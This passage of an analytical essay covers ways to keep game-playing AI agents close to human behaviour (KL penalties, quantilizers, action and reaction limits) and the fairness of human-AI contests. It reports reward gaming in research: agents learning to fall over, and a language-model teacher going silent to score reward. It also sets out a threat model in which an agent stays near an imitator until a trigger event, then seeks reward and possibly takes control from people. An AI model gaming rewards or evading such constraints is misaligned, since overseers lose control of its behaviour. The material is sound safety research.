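| Allie | 55.7% | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | No |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, managed 53.7%, more than either of the first two Maias. Part of the later improvement came from letting programs see the moves that led to a position, since people follow plans. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted substantially better when it received the seven previous positions as well as the current one. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses both the history of the game and the clock. It predicted 55.2% of moves, while a version that saw only the current position predicted 47.6%. (The test was a different one, so these figures don't rank it against Maia-3.)

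An accuracy of 57% is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum achievable. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the maximum for amateurs is far below 100%, because even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. *CogniPlay* criticises the original Maia work for not estimating this maximum. Accuracy may also miss much of what makes play look human. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training on particular players' games raised Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5%, and takes this as a sign that accuracy is poorly suited to judging style.

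Imitating chess players of a given strength does not produce a program of that strength either. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they imitate, because averaging over many players removes each one's mistakes. The strongest network learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 and falls hundreds of Elo points short of them, except in the fastest games. Good players calculate, and a network that only recognises patterns can't fully reproduce the results of that calculation.

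They corrected this by adding Monte Carlo tree search that starts from Maia's probabilities. A constant in the search formula controls how readily the program departs from those probabilities, and it works much like $\lambda$. The strongest Maia alone predicted 53.2% of moves by players at its own level. With 50 simulated continuations per move and a moderate setting of the constant, accuracy rose to 54.3%, but with the weakest pull towards human play it fell to 52.4%. In chess and Go, well-chosen settings predicted people's moves better than imitation alone did and also won more than 85% of games against the plain imitator, a lead of about 300 Elo points.

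The team found a similar pattern in a seven-player version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their agent predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning without such an anchor predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves.

Over some range, more search makes an agent both stronger and more human. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes this further by combining Maia-3 with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Maia-3 proposes 16 likely moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network trained on human games adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, accuracy in predicting their moves rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was especially large where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw that the human player had noticed.

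This works well for someone who wants a realistic grandmaster to practise against. But the program resembles an elite player more closely because it uses an engine far stronger than any person. The final network selects the human-like move, which does not prevent anyone from using the same engine to play the best move instead.

Carlson also found that, at ratings above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the moves in the unfiltered records came from openly labelled computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. After he removed these accounts, his test at that level covered only 105 people. A designer who kept them would have matched the agent's behaviour largely to that of machines.

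### Sampling from the better human actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a different way to stay near human behaviour. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward and keeps the best fraction $q$, weighted by how likely people are to take each action. It then picks one of these at random. If $q$ is 1, the agent imitates people, and as $q$ approaches 0, it picks the best action that people ever take.

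Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central property. If people take action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

In the two-move example, the best 10% of human behaviour consists of the strange move (1%) and some plays of the ordinary move (9%). A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore plays the strange move 10% of the time, however high that move's reward is. An agent with a fixed KL penalty would play it more and more often as its reward grew.

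The bound also applies to harm that the reward does not measure. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is at most ten times the cost of relying on the human distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from.

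Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. An agent that applies $q = 0.1$ separately to ten decisions could make a particular sequence of ten actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is among people. A designer can avoid this by ranking whole games instead of single moves, but then needs many recorded games. Carey had 380 recordings of a pinball video game, so the best 1% was about four recordings.

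Carey tested quantilizers on that game and on two simulated control tasks, with rewards that didn't quite match what the designer wanted. In all three, an ordinary reinforcement learner exploited the difference. One agent, meant to hop forward but rewarded for leaning forward, learned to fall over. The quantilizers did better than these agents but clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, with $q = 0.01$. In the other two they did somewhat worse. Their theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, where they showed no clear advantage, so the results probably depended more on imperfect learning from few examples than on the theory.

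*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that such methods are unlikely to be cost-effective safety measures. Making an agent optimise less strongly restricts its planning and execution everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be harmless.

### Rare actions and small averages

A few decisions can settle a match, so an agent might stay close to human play on average and still be superhuman in those decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions in a game and copies human probabilities exactly on 990 of them. On the other ten, it takes an action that people take once in a thousand times. Each of these adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats to the divergence. The total is 69 nats, or 0.069 per decision, which is slightly less than the divergence of the agent in the table that plays its strange move 7% of the time instead of 1%.

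Move-matching has the same weakness. A person who secretly consults a chess engine for two moves in a 40-move game changes their accuracy by at most five percentage points, but those two moves may win the game.

Average APM caused the same problem in AlphaStar's December 2018 matches, and a limit on the total is again stricter than a limit on the average. A budget of 10 nats for the whole game would allow one of the thousand-to-one actions but not two, though one might still be enough.

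### Why closeness to an imitator may not be closeness to people

Cohen, Bengio and Russell, who had also proposed banning long-term planning agents, raise a more fundamental objection with Marcus Hutter in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Designers can't directly measure an agent's distance from people, so they measure its distance from a model that has learned to predict people. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can stay close to such a model while doing things no person would do.

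KL divergence makes this possible because it doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% to allow for uncertainty. The imitator is then very close to people. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

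The danger is greatest in new situations. An imitator that reasons carefully should be uncertain about what people would do there, and should give some probability to many actions they would in fact refuse. An agent seeking reward can search those actions for one that brings high reward.

Simple behaviour is especially hard for the imitator to rule out. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and trusts shorter programs more, halving a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Take any explanation of how people act, and change it to say that they act this way until some event $E$ happens and pursue maximum reward from then on. The changed program is longer by about

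$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d \text{ bits}$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $x$, $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The remaining term accounts for a number that sets how much reward the search aims for. If $E$ has never happened, both explanations fit the records equally well, so the imitator must give the reward-seeking explanation at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight it gives the original.

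An agent that waits for $E$ and then pursues reward without restraint diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it continues afterwards. If $\Delta$ were 30, this would be about 21 nats. This matters for safety if taking control from people is the surest way to get maximum reward, because such a policy may have a short description even though no person in the records would follow it.

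Collecting more human data helps very little. It rules out the events that have already happened, so $E$ must be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty, but it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a rewarding strategy. They instead gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation.

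With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring program rated its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Silence was unlikely at first, so starting it used much of the budget, but once both sides were silent, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. Another language model compared the conversations and rated Mixtral's unmodified teacher better than the 10-nat agent about 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time.

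A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to settle on behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent the way the agent did even that often. The agent's silences were at least as common in longer conversations, although the same budget covered more words. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per word.

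The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour. The theorem also requires the most rewarding behaviour to be generally simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show this, and that their ideal imitator is unrealistic. Success is often easier to recognise than normal conduct, which weakens the objection that a system able to recognise what earns reward in a new situation could probably also recognise what people would normally do there. For example, it can be clear that a treatment has cured malaria even if the steps that led to it look like nothing a person has done before.

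The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers every reasonably plausible explanation of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to do something, so an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

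### How players recognised AlphaStar

In 2019, DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymous ladder games, so human opponents could judge its behaviour without knowing what they were facing. AlphaStar kept to roughly human action rates, and Korzekwa found no clear evidence that anyone identified it during a match, though some players worked it out afterwards.

One was Lowko, a Dutch player in the top 2% who broadcasts his games. Near the end of a match he had clearly won, his opponent lifted its buildings off the ground and flew workers into his base to attack his units. When he watched the recording, he saw that the opponent had used no control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that let players select a set of units instantly. Korzekwa knows of no high-level player who does without them. Other people then published recordings of opponents that didn't use control groups either. Some of these opponents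 had also trapped themselves inside their own bases with badly placed buildings.

Players picked out these games partly because the control groups were missing, so the recordings can't show how consistently the agent played without them. But players identified the agent well enough to disrupt the experiment. Vinyals and colleagues stopped testing the anonymous half-trained version because players had identified it after 50 games, and they spread the final version's games over several accounts.

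The missing control groups show how a behavioural limit can fail to cover something obvious to a person. Each of AlphaStar's commands listed the units that would carry it out, and DeepMind converted the human games into the same format before training on them. Selecting units with a shortcut would have looked the same in that data as dragging a box around them. The KL penalty could therefore compare which units AlphaStar and people chose to command, but not how they selected them.

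## The view that no set of limits makes an agent and a human equal

By late 2019 DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, its view of the map and how far it strayed from human play, but players still noticed that it used no control groups. Canaan and colleagues think there will always be a difference of this kind. They argue that no contest between a person and a machine can be completely fair, and that winning one can't show that a machine has human-level intelligence.

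The argument begins with the common idea that a sporting contest is unfair if circumstances that shouldn't affect the game substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if players who could lift more weight started with better pieces, but nobody calls it unfair that the strongest lifter wins at weightlifting.

### Seven kinds of unfairness

Their seven dimensions cover far more than perception and action.

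| Dimension | What it compares | An example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | OpenAI Five received the health of every visible unit at once, while people have to click on units to check |
| Output | Which actions each side has, and how fast and exact they are | A program can name its target, while a person has to aim a mouse |
| Experience | How much each side has practised | Each agent that beat MaNa had played up to 200 years of StarCraft |
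| Knowledge | What each side has received from others | Deep Blue used stored openings and endgames, which players can't consult during a match |
| Compute | How much processing each side can do | AlphaGo simulated continuations, while players can't use a spare board |
| Psychological | How far emotion and fatigue affect each side | Kasparov felt fear and needed rest, and Deep Blue did not |
| Common sense | What each side knows about the world outside the game | A new player guesses that coins are worth collecting and that a cracked wall will break |

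Contests between people usually regulate only the first two and treat the other five as skill. This works because people differ within a fairly narrow range, since all of them have human brains and only a few decades to practise. The rules of chess never had to limit calculation, because no player could examine millions of positions a second. Spectators who object to a machine's calculation therefore need not be applying a double standard.

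A designer could try to close the remaining gaps by helping the person. If Deep Blue has tables of openings, Kasparov could have them too, along with spare boards for trying out moves. Because IBM's team prepared for him specifically, he could also be given the machine's earlier games (he complained that he hadn't seen any) or even its source code. Canaan and colleagues connect this to the extended mind, the philosophical idea that the tools a person thinks with can count as part of that person's mind. On that view, it is hard to say where the help should stop. In the extreme case, the player gets the program itself, and the same algorithm chooses the moves for both sides.

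Restricting the machine has a similar problem. Critics might forbid its tables, then its search, then its trained network. They could describe any of these techniques as following written instructions and dismiss it as mere calculation, so no victory would ever count.

Some of the gaps are also hard to measure. Matching computation by energy use is difficult because nobody can easily say how much of a person's energy goes into the game and how much into staying alive, or whether to include the years spent learning. Counting neurons or storage is harder still, and estimates of the brain's computation span several orders of magnitude. A designer could imitate the effects of emotion by adding random errors to a program's judgement in tense positions, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

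Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require an opponent essentially equivalent to "a real, flesh-and-blood human", with a full history of human experiences, in which case the contest would no longer test a machine.

### Whether speed is part of the skill

Canaan and colleagues classify reaction speed as output, which contests between people regulate. A former semi-professional StarCraft player, commenting on Korzekwa's analysis of AlphaStar, argued that much of what looks like physical speed is thought. In his view, skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions quickly. A beginner needs seconds to find the next move, while a professional needs milliseconds because years of practice have made responses to common situations instinctive.

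The commenter's evidence is that professionals can press keys much faster than they do in a fight, as MaNa did when he switched pointlessly between hotkeys, so something other than their fingers must slow them down. He compares this to speed chess, where AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, would easily beat a human who has no trouble moving the pieces. He expects that an agent with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would make largely the same moves that people called inhuman in AlphaStar. If so, a cap at human combat speed removes the ability that separates professionals from amateurs.

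He probably underestimates how much players' hands limit their speed. Tapping two keys is much easier than clicking on scattered units, which Fitts's law suggests nobody could do at the same rate. Researchers could separate the effects of slow hands and slow decisions by having professionals rehearse one fixed fight until they knew every command in advance. If the professionals still couldn't match AlphaStar's pace, slow decisions wouldn't be the reason.

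Other players replied that enough speed makes the rest of the game unnecessary. For example, a large army of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, should lose to a large army of Immortals. A player who teleports each wounded Stalker away in time can win anyway, and then has little need to scout or adapt. The former semi-professional partly agrees. He says that researchers who want to test long-term planning should have chosen another game, and suggests Frozen Synapse, in which players plan their turns in advance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which skill a researcher wants to measure, since making fast decisions is also a skill.

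### Whether a partial limit is arbitrary

A critic who wins a fair action rate can then demand fair aim, then fair eyesight, and so on indefinitely. Canaan and colleagues say that unfair contests can still have value, and observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often build versions that rely less on fast reactions or human expertise. They don't go as far as concluding that any partial limit is arbitrary if complete parity is impossible.

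The inference fails because an agent and a human need to be equal only in the factors that could explain the result. AlphaGo had no information about coins or cracked walls, but this made no difference to its match with Lee Sedol. Even a relevant gap doesn't undermine the comparison if it favoured the loser. The main difficulty arises when each side has a relevant advantage. If an agent reacts faster than a person but has less knowledge of the world, it might win because of its speed or lose because of its limited knowledge, and a researcher would learn little about its judgement either way.

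The argument of Canaan and colleagues is strongest against the claim they were addressing, that a program has human-level intelligence, because almost any human ability could bear on that. It is much weaker when the question is narrow. Fairness to the players is a different standard. Peter Stone and colleagues, in their rules for football between robots and people, aim to preserve "the essence of the game". They would stop robots from running much faster than people or communicating by sounds people can't hear, but they don't require robots to have a person's life experience. In DeepMind's October 2019 post, TLO applied a similar standard when he called the revised AlphaStar fair because playing it felt like a "real" game of StarCraft.

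The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how designers can choose limits to suit a narrow question. It tests how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. To narrow the gaps in knowledge and common sense, the designers allow only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

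Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the score for each level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; (h/a)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Thinking between actions costs nothing. The designers made that choice deliberately, and it would be a serious omission for someone who wanted to limit an agent's thinking.

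Their choices settle many arguments about fairness but not all. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a game. This harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. This is the same problem as Kasparov's spare boards, except that here the machine gets the extra help. Whether the higher score belongs to the model depends on which tools count as part of the player.

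The format of the input also affects the score. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several formats. When the grid arrived as a table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. When it arrived as a picture, the model finished in 12 to 24. When the model also had a description of the layout and could write code, it needed six. The human baseline was about ten, so under the formula the model could score zero with the table, between 17% and 69% with the picture, and the maximum with the description and code. This was a single trial on one easy level, and the last improvement came from a tool as well as from better input. But the designers had meant to test reasoning and not perception, and in this trial whether the model could play the level still depended on the format.

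A partial limit can therefore be meaningful if its designers say what question they chose it for and report which conditions they did not limit.

### What people have that a cap can't supply

Limits only reduce an agent's abilities, so they can't remove an advantage that people have. Canaan and colleagues point out that each side still has an advantage when the agent is given the screen image, a common proposal for fairer input. The agent can judge more accurately whether a target is within range, while a person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess at once which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid.

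People also learn from less practice. Julian Togelius, who co-wrote the fairness paper, returned to this subject with other colleagues in 2026. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they compared a curiosity-driven agent, which may need four million keyboard inputs (about 37 hours of continuous play) to finish a game, with an average person, who usually works out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

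This gap depends on the unit. In hours, the agent needs about four times as much play as the person. It makes four million inputs in its 37 hours, or 30 a second. A person making five inputs a second, which is fast, would make 180,000 in ten hours, so the agent needs at least 22 times as many inputs. The person learns faster by either measure, but a rule giving both sides equal time would favour the person much less than a rule giving them equal numbers of inputs.

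Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI must learn to play the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person would need, without earlier training on them. They expected that a language model would almost certainly fail at any game it hadn't seen. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* adds that even changing the colours on the screen can make an agent trained by reinforcement learning fail. GPT-6 Astra's results have since made the prediction about language models out of date, at least for small turn-based games, but they don't show that a model could learn a large commercial game in real time.

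Testing on many games also answers part of Canaan and colleagues' argument that success at any single game can't establish human-level intelligence. *AI GameStore* proposes sampling from all the games people might design for one another, and comparing a machine with a typical human player who has the same gameplay budget. This reduces the advantage of a program built for one game. But people design games to suit people, so the sample favours humans. That is reasonable for measuring how well a machine copes with human pastimes, but less so for measuring its general intelligence.

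Some researchers would still compare AI with humans, but without giving a single overall verdict. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) agrees that claims of human-level performance depend on the benchmark and on which people took part, who are often only graduate students or colleagues. It proposes 18 separate scales of ability and knowledge. Nearly everyone succeeds at a level 0 task. About one person in $B^5$ succeeds at level 5, where $B$ comes from human test results, so if $B$ were 10, about one person in 100,000 would succeed. An AI could then be far above most people on one scale and below them on another, with no need to average the two.

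Voudouris and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recommend the methods psychologists use to compare humans with other animals. Psychologists can't give a crow and a child the same body or upbringing, but they can vary a task to find out why one succeeds and the other fails. The same approach suits machines, though it uses a series of experiments instead of a single fair match.

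### Limits with no human standard

Another commenter on the AlphaStar matches wanted to stop copying human limits altogether. He distinguished limits meant to be fair from limits meant to make an agent's play interesting to watch and analyse. The second kind don't have to resemble human ones. He suggested a single limit, a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds, roughly twice a simple human reaction time. Perfect clicking would help much less if the target had moved by the time each command took effect, and the agent would have to think further ahead. Designers then wouldn't need to measure human aim, attention and action rates separately.

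Judging a limit by the play it produces avoids the argument that no set of limits makes an agent and a human equal. But designers still need a way to recognise rich strategy, such as the variety of armies that win. One reply was that players discovered much of StarCraft's depth by exploiting quirks the game's designers never planned, so an agent forbidden to look for its own quirks would face a different task from theirs. Nobody has tested whether a long delay alone would have given AlphaStar a wider range of strategies.

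Haomiao Huang disagreed with the complaints about AlphaStar. In a 2019 article, as summarised by Canaan and colleagues, he argued that it was good that the agent found a strategy that made full use of its advantages, because DeepMind was using StarCraft to develop techniques for complex real-world problems. Canaan and colleagues add that fast actions and access to more information than people can process could be extremely desirable in such work.

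This is a good reason not to impose human limits if an engineer wants the best possible controller, but it isn't evidence about whether AlphaStar made better decisions than MaNa. An advantage that people can't match is also a reason for concern for someone worried about keeping control of an agent. It is uncertain how much of AlphaStar's control would carry over to real equipment, because the game gave it exact positions and carried out its commands without error, while a robot's sensors and motors are imperfect.

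## How much advantage remains when actions are held to human limits

An agent's residual advantage is how much of its superiority over humans remains after one channel (perception, action or thinking) is held to human limits. In chess, limiting an agent's actions removes almost none of its advantage, because physically moving the pieces gives neither player an edge.

### Forty moves and 205 bits

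Each side in chess makes one move per turn, and specifying one of 35 legal moves takes about 5.1 bits. Berner and colleagues give 80 moves as a typical game, or 40 for each player, so a beginner, a champion and a computer can each convey at most about 205 bits in a game, roughly the content of 26 typed characters.

Within that limit, players differ enormously. The Elo formula predicts the share of points $E$ that a player will take from an opponent whose rating is $D$ points lower:

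$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With a gap of 800 points, $E = 1/(1 + 0.01) \approx 99\%$. That is about the gap between a strong club player at 2000 and one of the best players in the world at 2800. The top player makes no more moves than the club player and has no more moves to choose from. A program rated 800 points above the top player would score about 99% against her, even if a person moved its pieces.

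The formula also works in reverse. If an agent takes a share $E$ of the points, its lead is

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{E}{1-E}$$

A researcher could measure residual advantage by having an agent play the same people with and without a cap on its actions, then comparing its lead in each case. Few experiments come close to this, because most use non-human opponents or change something else at the same time.

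### Why a cap on output leaves the choice free

The chess result has a general explanation. A cap on output limits how much information an agent can send to the world, but not how well it chooses what to send. An agent capped at $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible courses of action, and its thinking determines which one it takes.

Entering a six-digit code into a safe takes six keystrokes and conveys $\log_2 10^6 \approx 20$ bits, whether the person is guessing or has worked out the code. A guesser succeeds once in a million attempts, while someone who has worked out the code succeeds every time.

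Very little information may separate a weak performance from a strong one. Suppose a club player would play like a champion if someone corrected five of her 40 moves. There are 658,008 ways to choose the five, so specifying which moves to correct takes 19.3 bits, and specifying the better moves takes another 25.6. The total is 45 bits, less than six typed characters. Five corrections may be too few, but even replacing all 40 moves would take only 205 bits.

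The argument has limits. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already draws every game against perfect play, so a better thinker has no advantage. A cap could also be so tight that the agent can't carry out the plan it has chosen. The argument also assumes that a good choice will still be good by the time the agent acts on it. That is true in chess, where the position stays the same while the player thinks, but it may not be in a shooting game, where enemies keep moving.

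### Capture the Flag with human aim

Speed and aim matter far more in Quake III Arena, where DeepMind's FTW agent played Capture the Flag. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the agent's success depended on speed and aim.

Two teams of two play for five minutes. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home while their team's flag is still there. Tagging an opponent with a gun-like gadget sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The maps are random, so nobody can learn one in advance.

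The agent received no internal game data except its points. It saw its first-person view as an 84 by 84 pixel image and sent gamepad-like commands about 15 times a second. People had a sharper, more up-to-date picture and finer controls.

Forty people, all with experience of first-person games, played in mixed teams without knowing which players were agents. On average, two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than two FTW agents. Several measurements suggest that the agents' reactions and aim contributed to this gap.

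| | FTW agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent appearing to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| The same, for successful tags | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The times include turning as well as reacting, because the clock starts when an opponent enters the player's 90-degree field of view and stops when the player fires with the opponent near the centre. In the last row, people have the advantage because they could hit distant opponents that the agents could not, perhaps because the agents saw such a coarse image.

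To find out how much aim mattered, the researchers interfered with the agents' ability to fire until their accuracy was about the same as humans'. The agents weren't retrained, so they kept tactics they had learned when about four in five of their shots hit. Against scripted bots of medium skill, they won less often than before but still more often than humans did. Aim therefore accounted for only part of their advantage.

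However, agents and humans now had about the same average difference in flags. A team can win more often without a better average margin if it is more consistent. For example, a team that wins every game by two flags has the same average margin as one that alternately wins by eight and loses by four. The agents' remaining advantage may have been mostly greater consistency, which is much less impressive than a lead of 16 flags.

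The same method gave an estimate for speed. The agents' win rate didn't fall until their average time to a successful tag rose above 375 ms, and at 448 ms they still won 85% of games. But 448 ms is still well below the human figure of 627 ms, and the win rate was already falling. The test was also lenient because the opponents were bots, and an agent fast enough to beat a weak opponent may be too slow to beat a good one.

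Other results from the same study suggest that speed wasn't what separated good players from poor ones. Jaderberg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in response time between the best fifth of the humans and the rest. A simpler agent with the same picture and controls never reached the level of the strong humans, so having a machine's hands didn't make an agent good at the game. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, because stronger agents generally responded faster than weaker ones too.)

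Two professional games testers also played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on one complicated map, they could beat the agents consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' usual routes, and they talked throughout the games so that they could avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. Their reactions and aim were presumably much the same in both tests, so their knowledge and planning decided whether they could overcome the agents' greater speed.

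### Training OpenAI Five to look further ahead

Another way to separate thinking from acting is to hold the interface fixed and vary only the thinking. Berner and colleagues did this with OpenAI Five by changing its reward horizon, which they define as

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for delayed rewards. A reward that arrives after a time $H$ counts for about 37% of its full value.

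They took an agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training in several separate runs. One run kept the old horizon for comparison, and others used longer ones, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes. A longer horizon gives later rewards more weight. A reward six minutes away counts for about 14% of its value with a horizon of 180 seconds and about 61% with a horizon of 12 minutes.

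Each new agent then played against the version from which training had resumed. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest one tested, though each further increase helped less. None of the agents acted more often, reacted sooner or saw more than the others, so the improvement must have come from choosing better actions. The agents may have fought better as well as planned better over the long term, since training changes everything an agent does.

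In 2019, the OpenAI Five team also trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the training environment. Rerun used the same network design as OpenAI Five and about a fifth of the computation. After two months, it was winning more than 98% of games against the version of OpenAI Five that had beaten the world champions. That win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 670 Elo points, even though the two agents had the same reaction time and controls.

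These matches were between machines, so they can't show how much of OpenAI Five's victory over people came from its decisions. They do show that its human-like reaction time left room for an agent to play much better. A designer who had set that delay in 2018 to keep the agent within reach of professionals would have found it steadily less effective as training continued.

### Gran Turismo with a quarter-second delay

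*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI built for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. It chose its steering, throttle and braking ten times a second. The team tried rates from 5 to 60 times a second and found no substantial gain above ten, even though racing seems to depend heavily on reactions.

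The agent acted only ten times a second but still reacted quickly, taking just 23 to 30 ms to receive an observation and respond. In the *Peer Review File* accompanying the paper, a referee asked how the agent would perform with a delay of 250 ms.

The team retrained GT Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms and had it drive alone against the clock on the Lago Maggiore track. It achieved a superhuman lap time with all three delays. This was a fairly demanding test, because people came closest to matching the agent on that track. In a time trial there in July 2021, GT Sophy's best lap took 114.249 seconds and the champion Valerio Gallo's took 114.466. Since the margin was so narrow, the delay can't have slowed the agent by more than a small fraction of a second per lap.

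A car at 200 km/h covers about 14 metres in 250 ms, but the agent could predict the car's position. Its input included the exact position of the track's edges for the next six seconds of driving, and the track never changed. A driver who knows what is coming can begin to turn before reaching the corner, so a constant delay does little harm.

The test removed one of GT Sophy's physical advantages but left others in place, so it doesn't show that the agent won through judgement. The agent received each tyre's load and slip angle, while people had to judge these from the picture, the sound and the feel of the wheel. J. Christian Gerdes, another referee, who works on full-size automated race cars, noted that human drivers also make errors in carrying out what they intend. He thought that anyone familiar with earlier work should expect an agent with GT Sophy's inputs to beat people in a time trial.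 The advantage GT Sophy kept after the delay may therefore come largely from better perception and more exact control.

Racing against other cars demands more judgement, and the results were mixed. On 2 July 2021, a team of four GT Sophys lost to four leading Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70, even though the agent was already faster than the best humans when it drove alone. In October, after its developers improved its training, enlarged its network and gave it better opponents to practise against, it won the rematch 104 to 52. It still made poor strategic decisions, such as overtaking at the first opportunity on a straight and leaving its opponent enough room to pass again before the corner.

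Wurman and colleagues didn't add a delay in any of these races. In their reply to the referees, they argued that reaction time plays some role in racing but isn't "the driving factor that it is in twitch games", which people win mainly through quick reflexes. They also thought that people's smoother control of the wheel and pedals offset the agent's faster reactions. Nobody has tested whether GT Sophy could still win with human reactions in traffic, where other drivers can act unexpectedly.

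### Solving unfamiliar games in fewer actions

Reaction time doesn't matter in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that scores players by how few actions they need. *ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as any input that affects the game, such as pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a step or clicking on a cell. Using tools between moves doesn't count. An agent that takes more than five times as many actions as the human baseline has to stop.

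The human figures come from 458 members of the public, mostly in groups of about ten per game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level was originally the second-best person's action count. A lucky early choice could distort that count, so ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median among people who finished the level. A score close to 100% now means solving nearly every level in about as many actions as that median person, or fewer.

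In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. None of this rise came from acting faster, but part of it may reflect better software for connecting the models to the games, since GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on which kind it used.

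The number of actions is more informative than the score. ARC Prize reports that, with OpenAI's own connecting software, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines, because it thought a machine would need far more exploration even when it eventually solved a game. That turned out to be true only of methods that try many options blindly. Once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it generally needed no more actions than a person.

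Each action in these games is a choice among at most 4,102 possibilities (4,096 cells and six keys), which takes about 12 bits. Astra therefore did as well as a person or better while sending about half as much information to the game. Limiting it to the number of actions a person takes would hardly have affected it.

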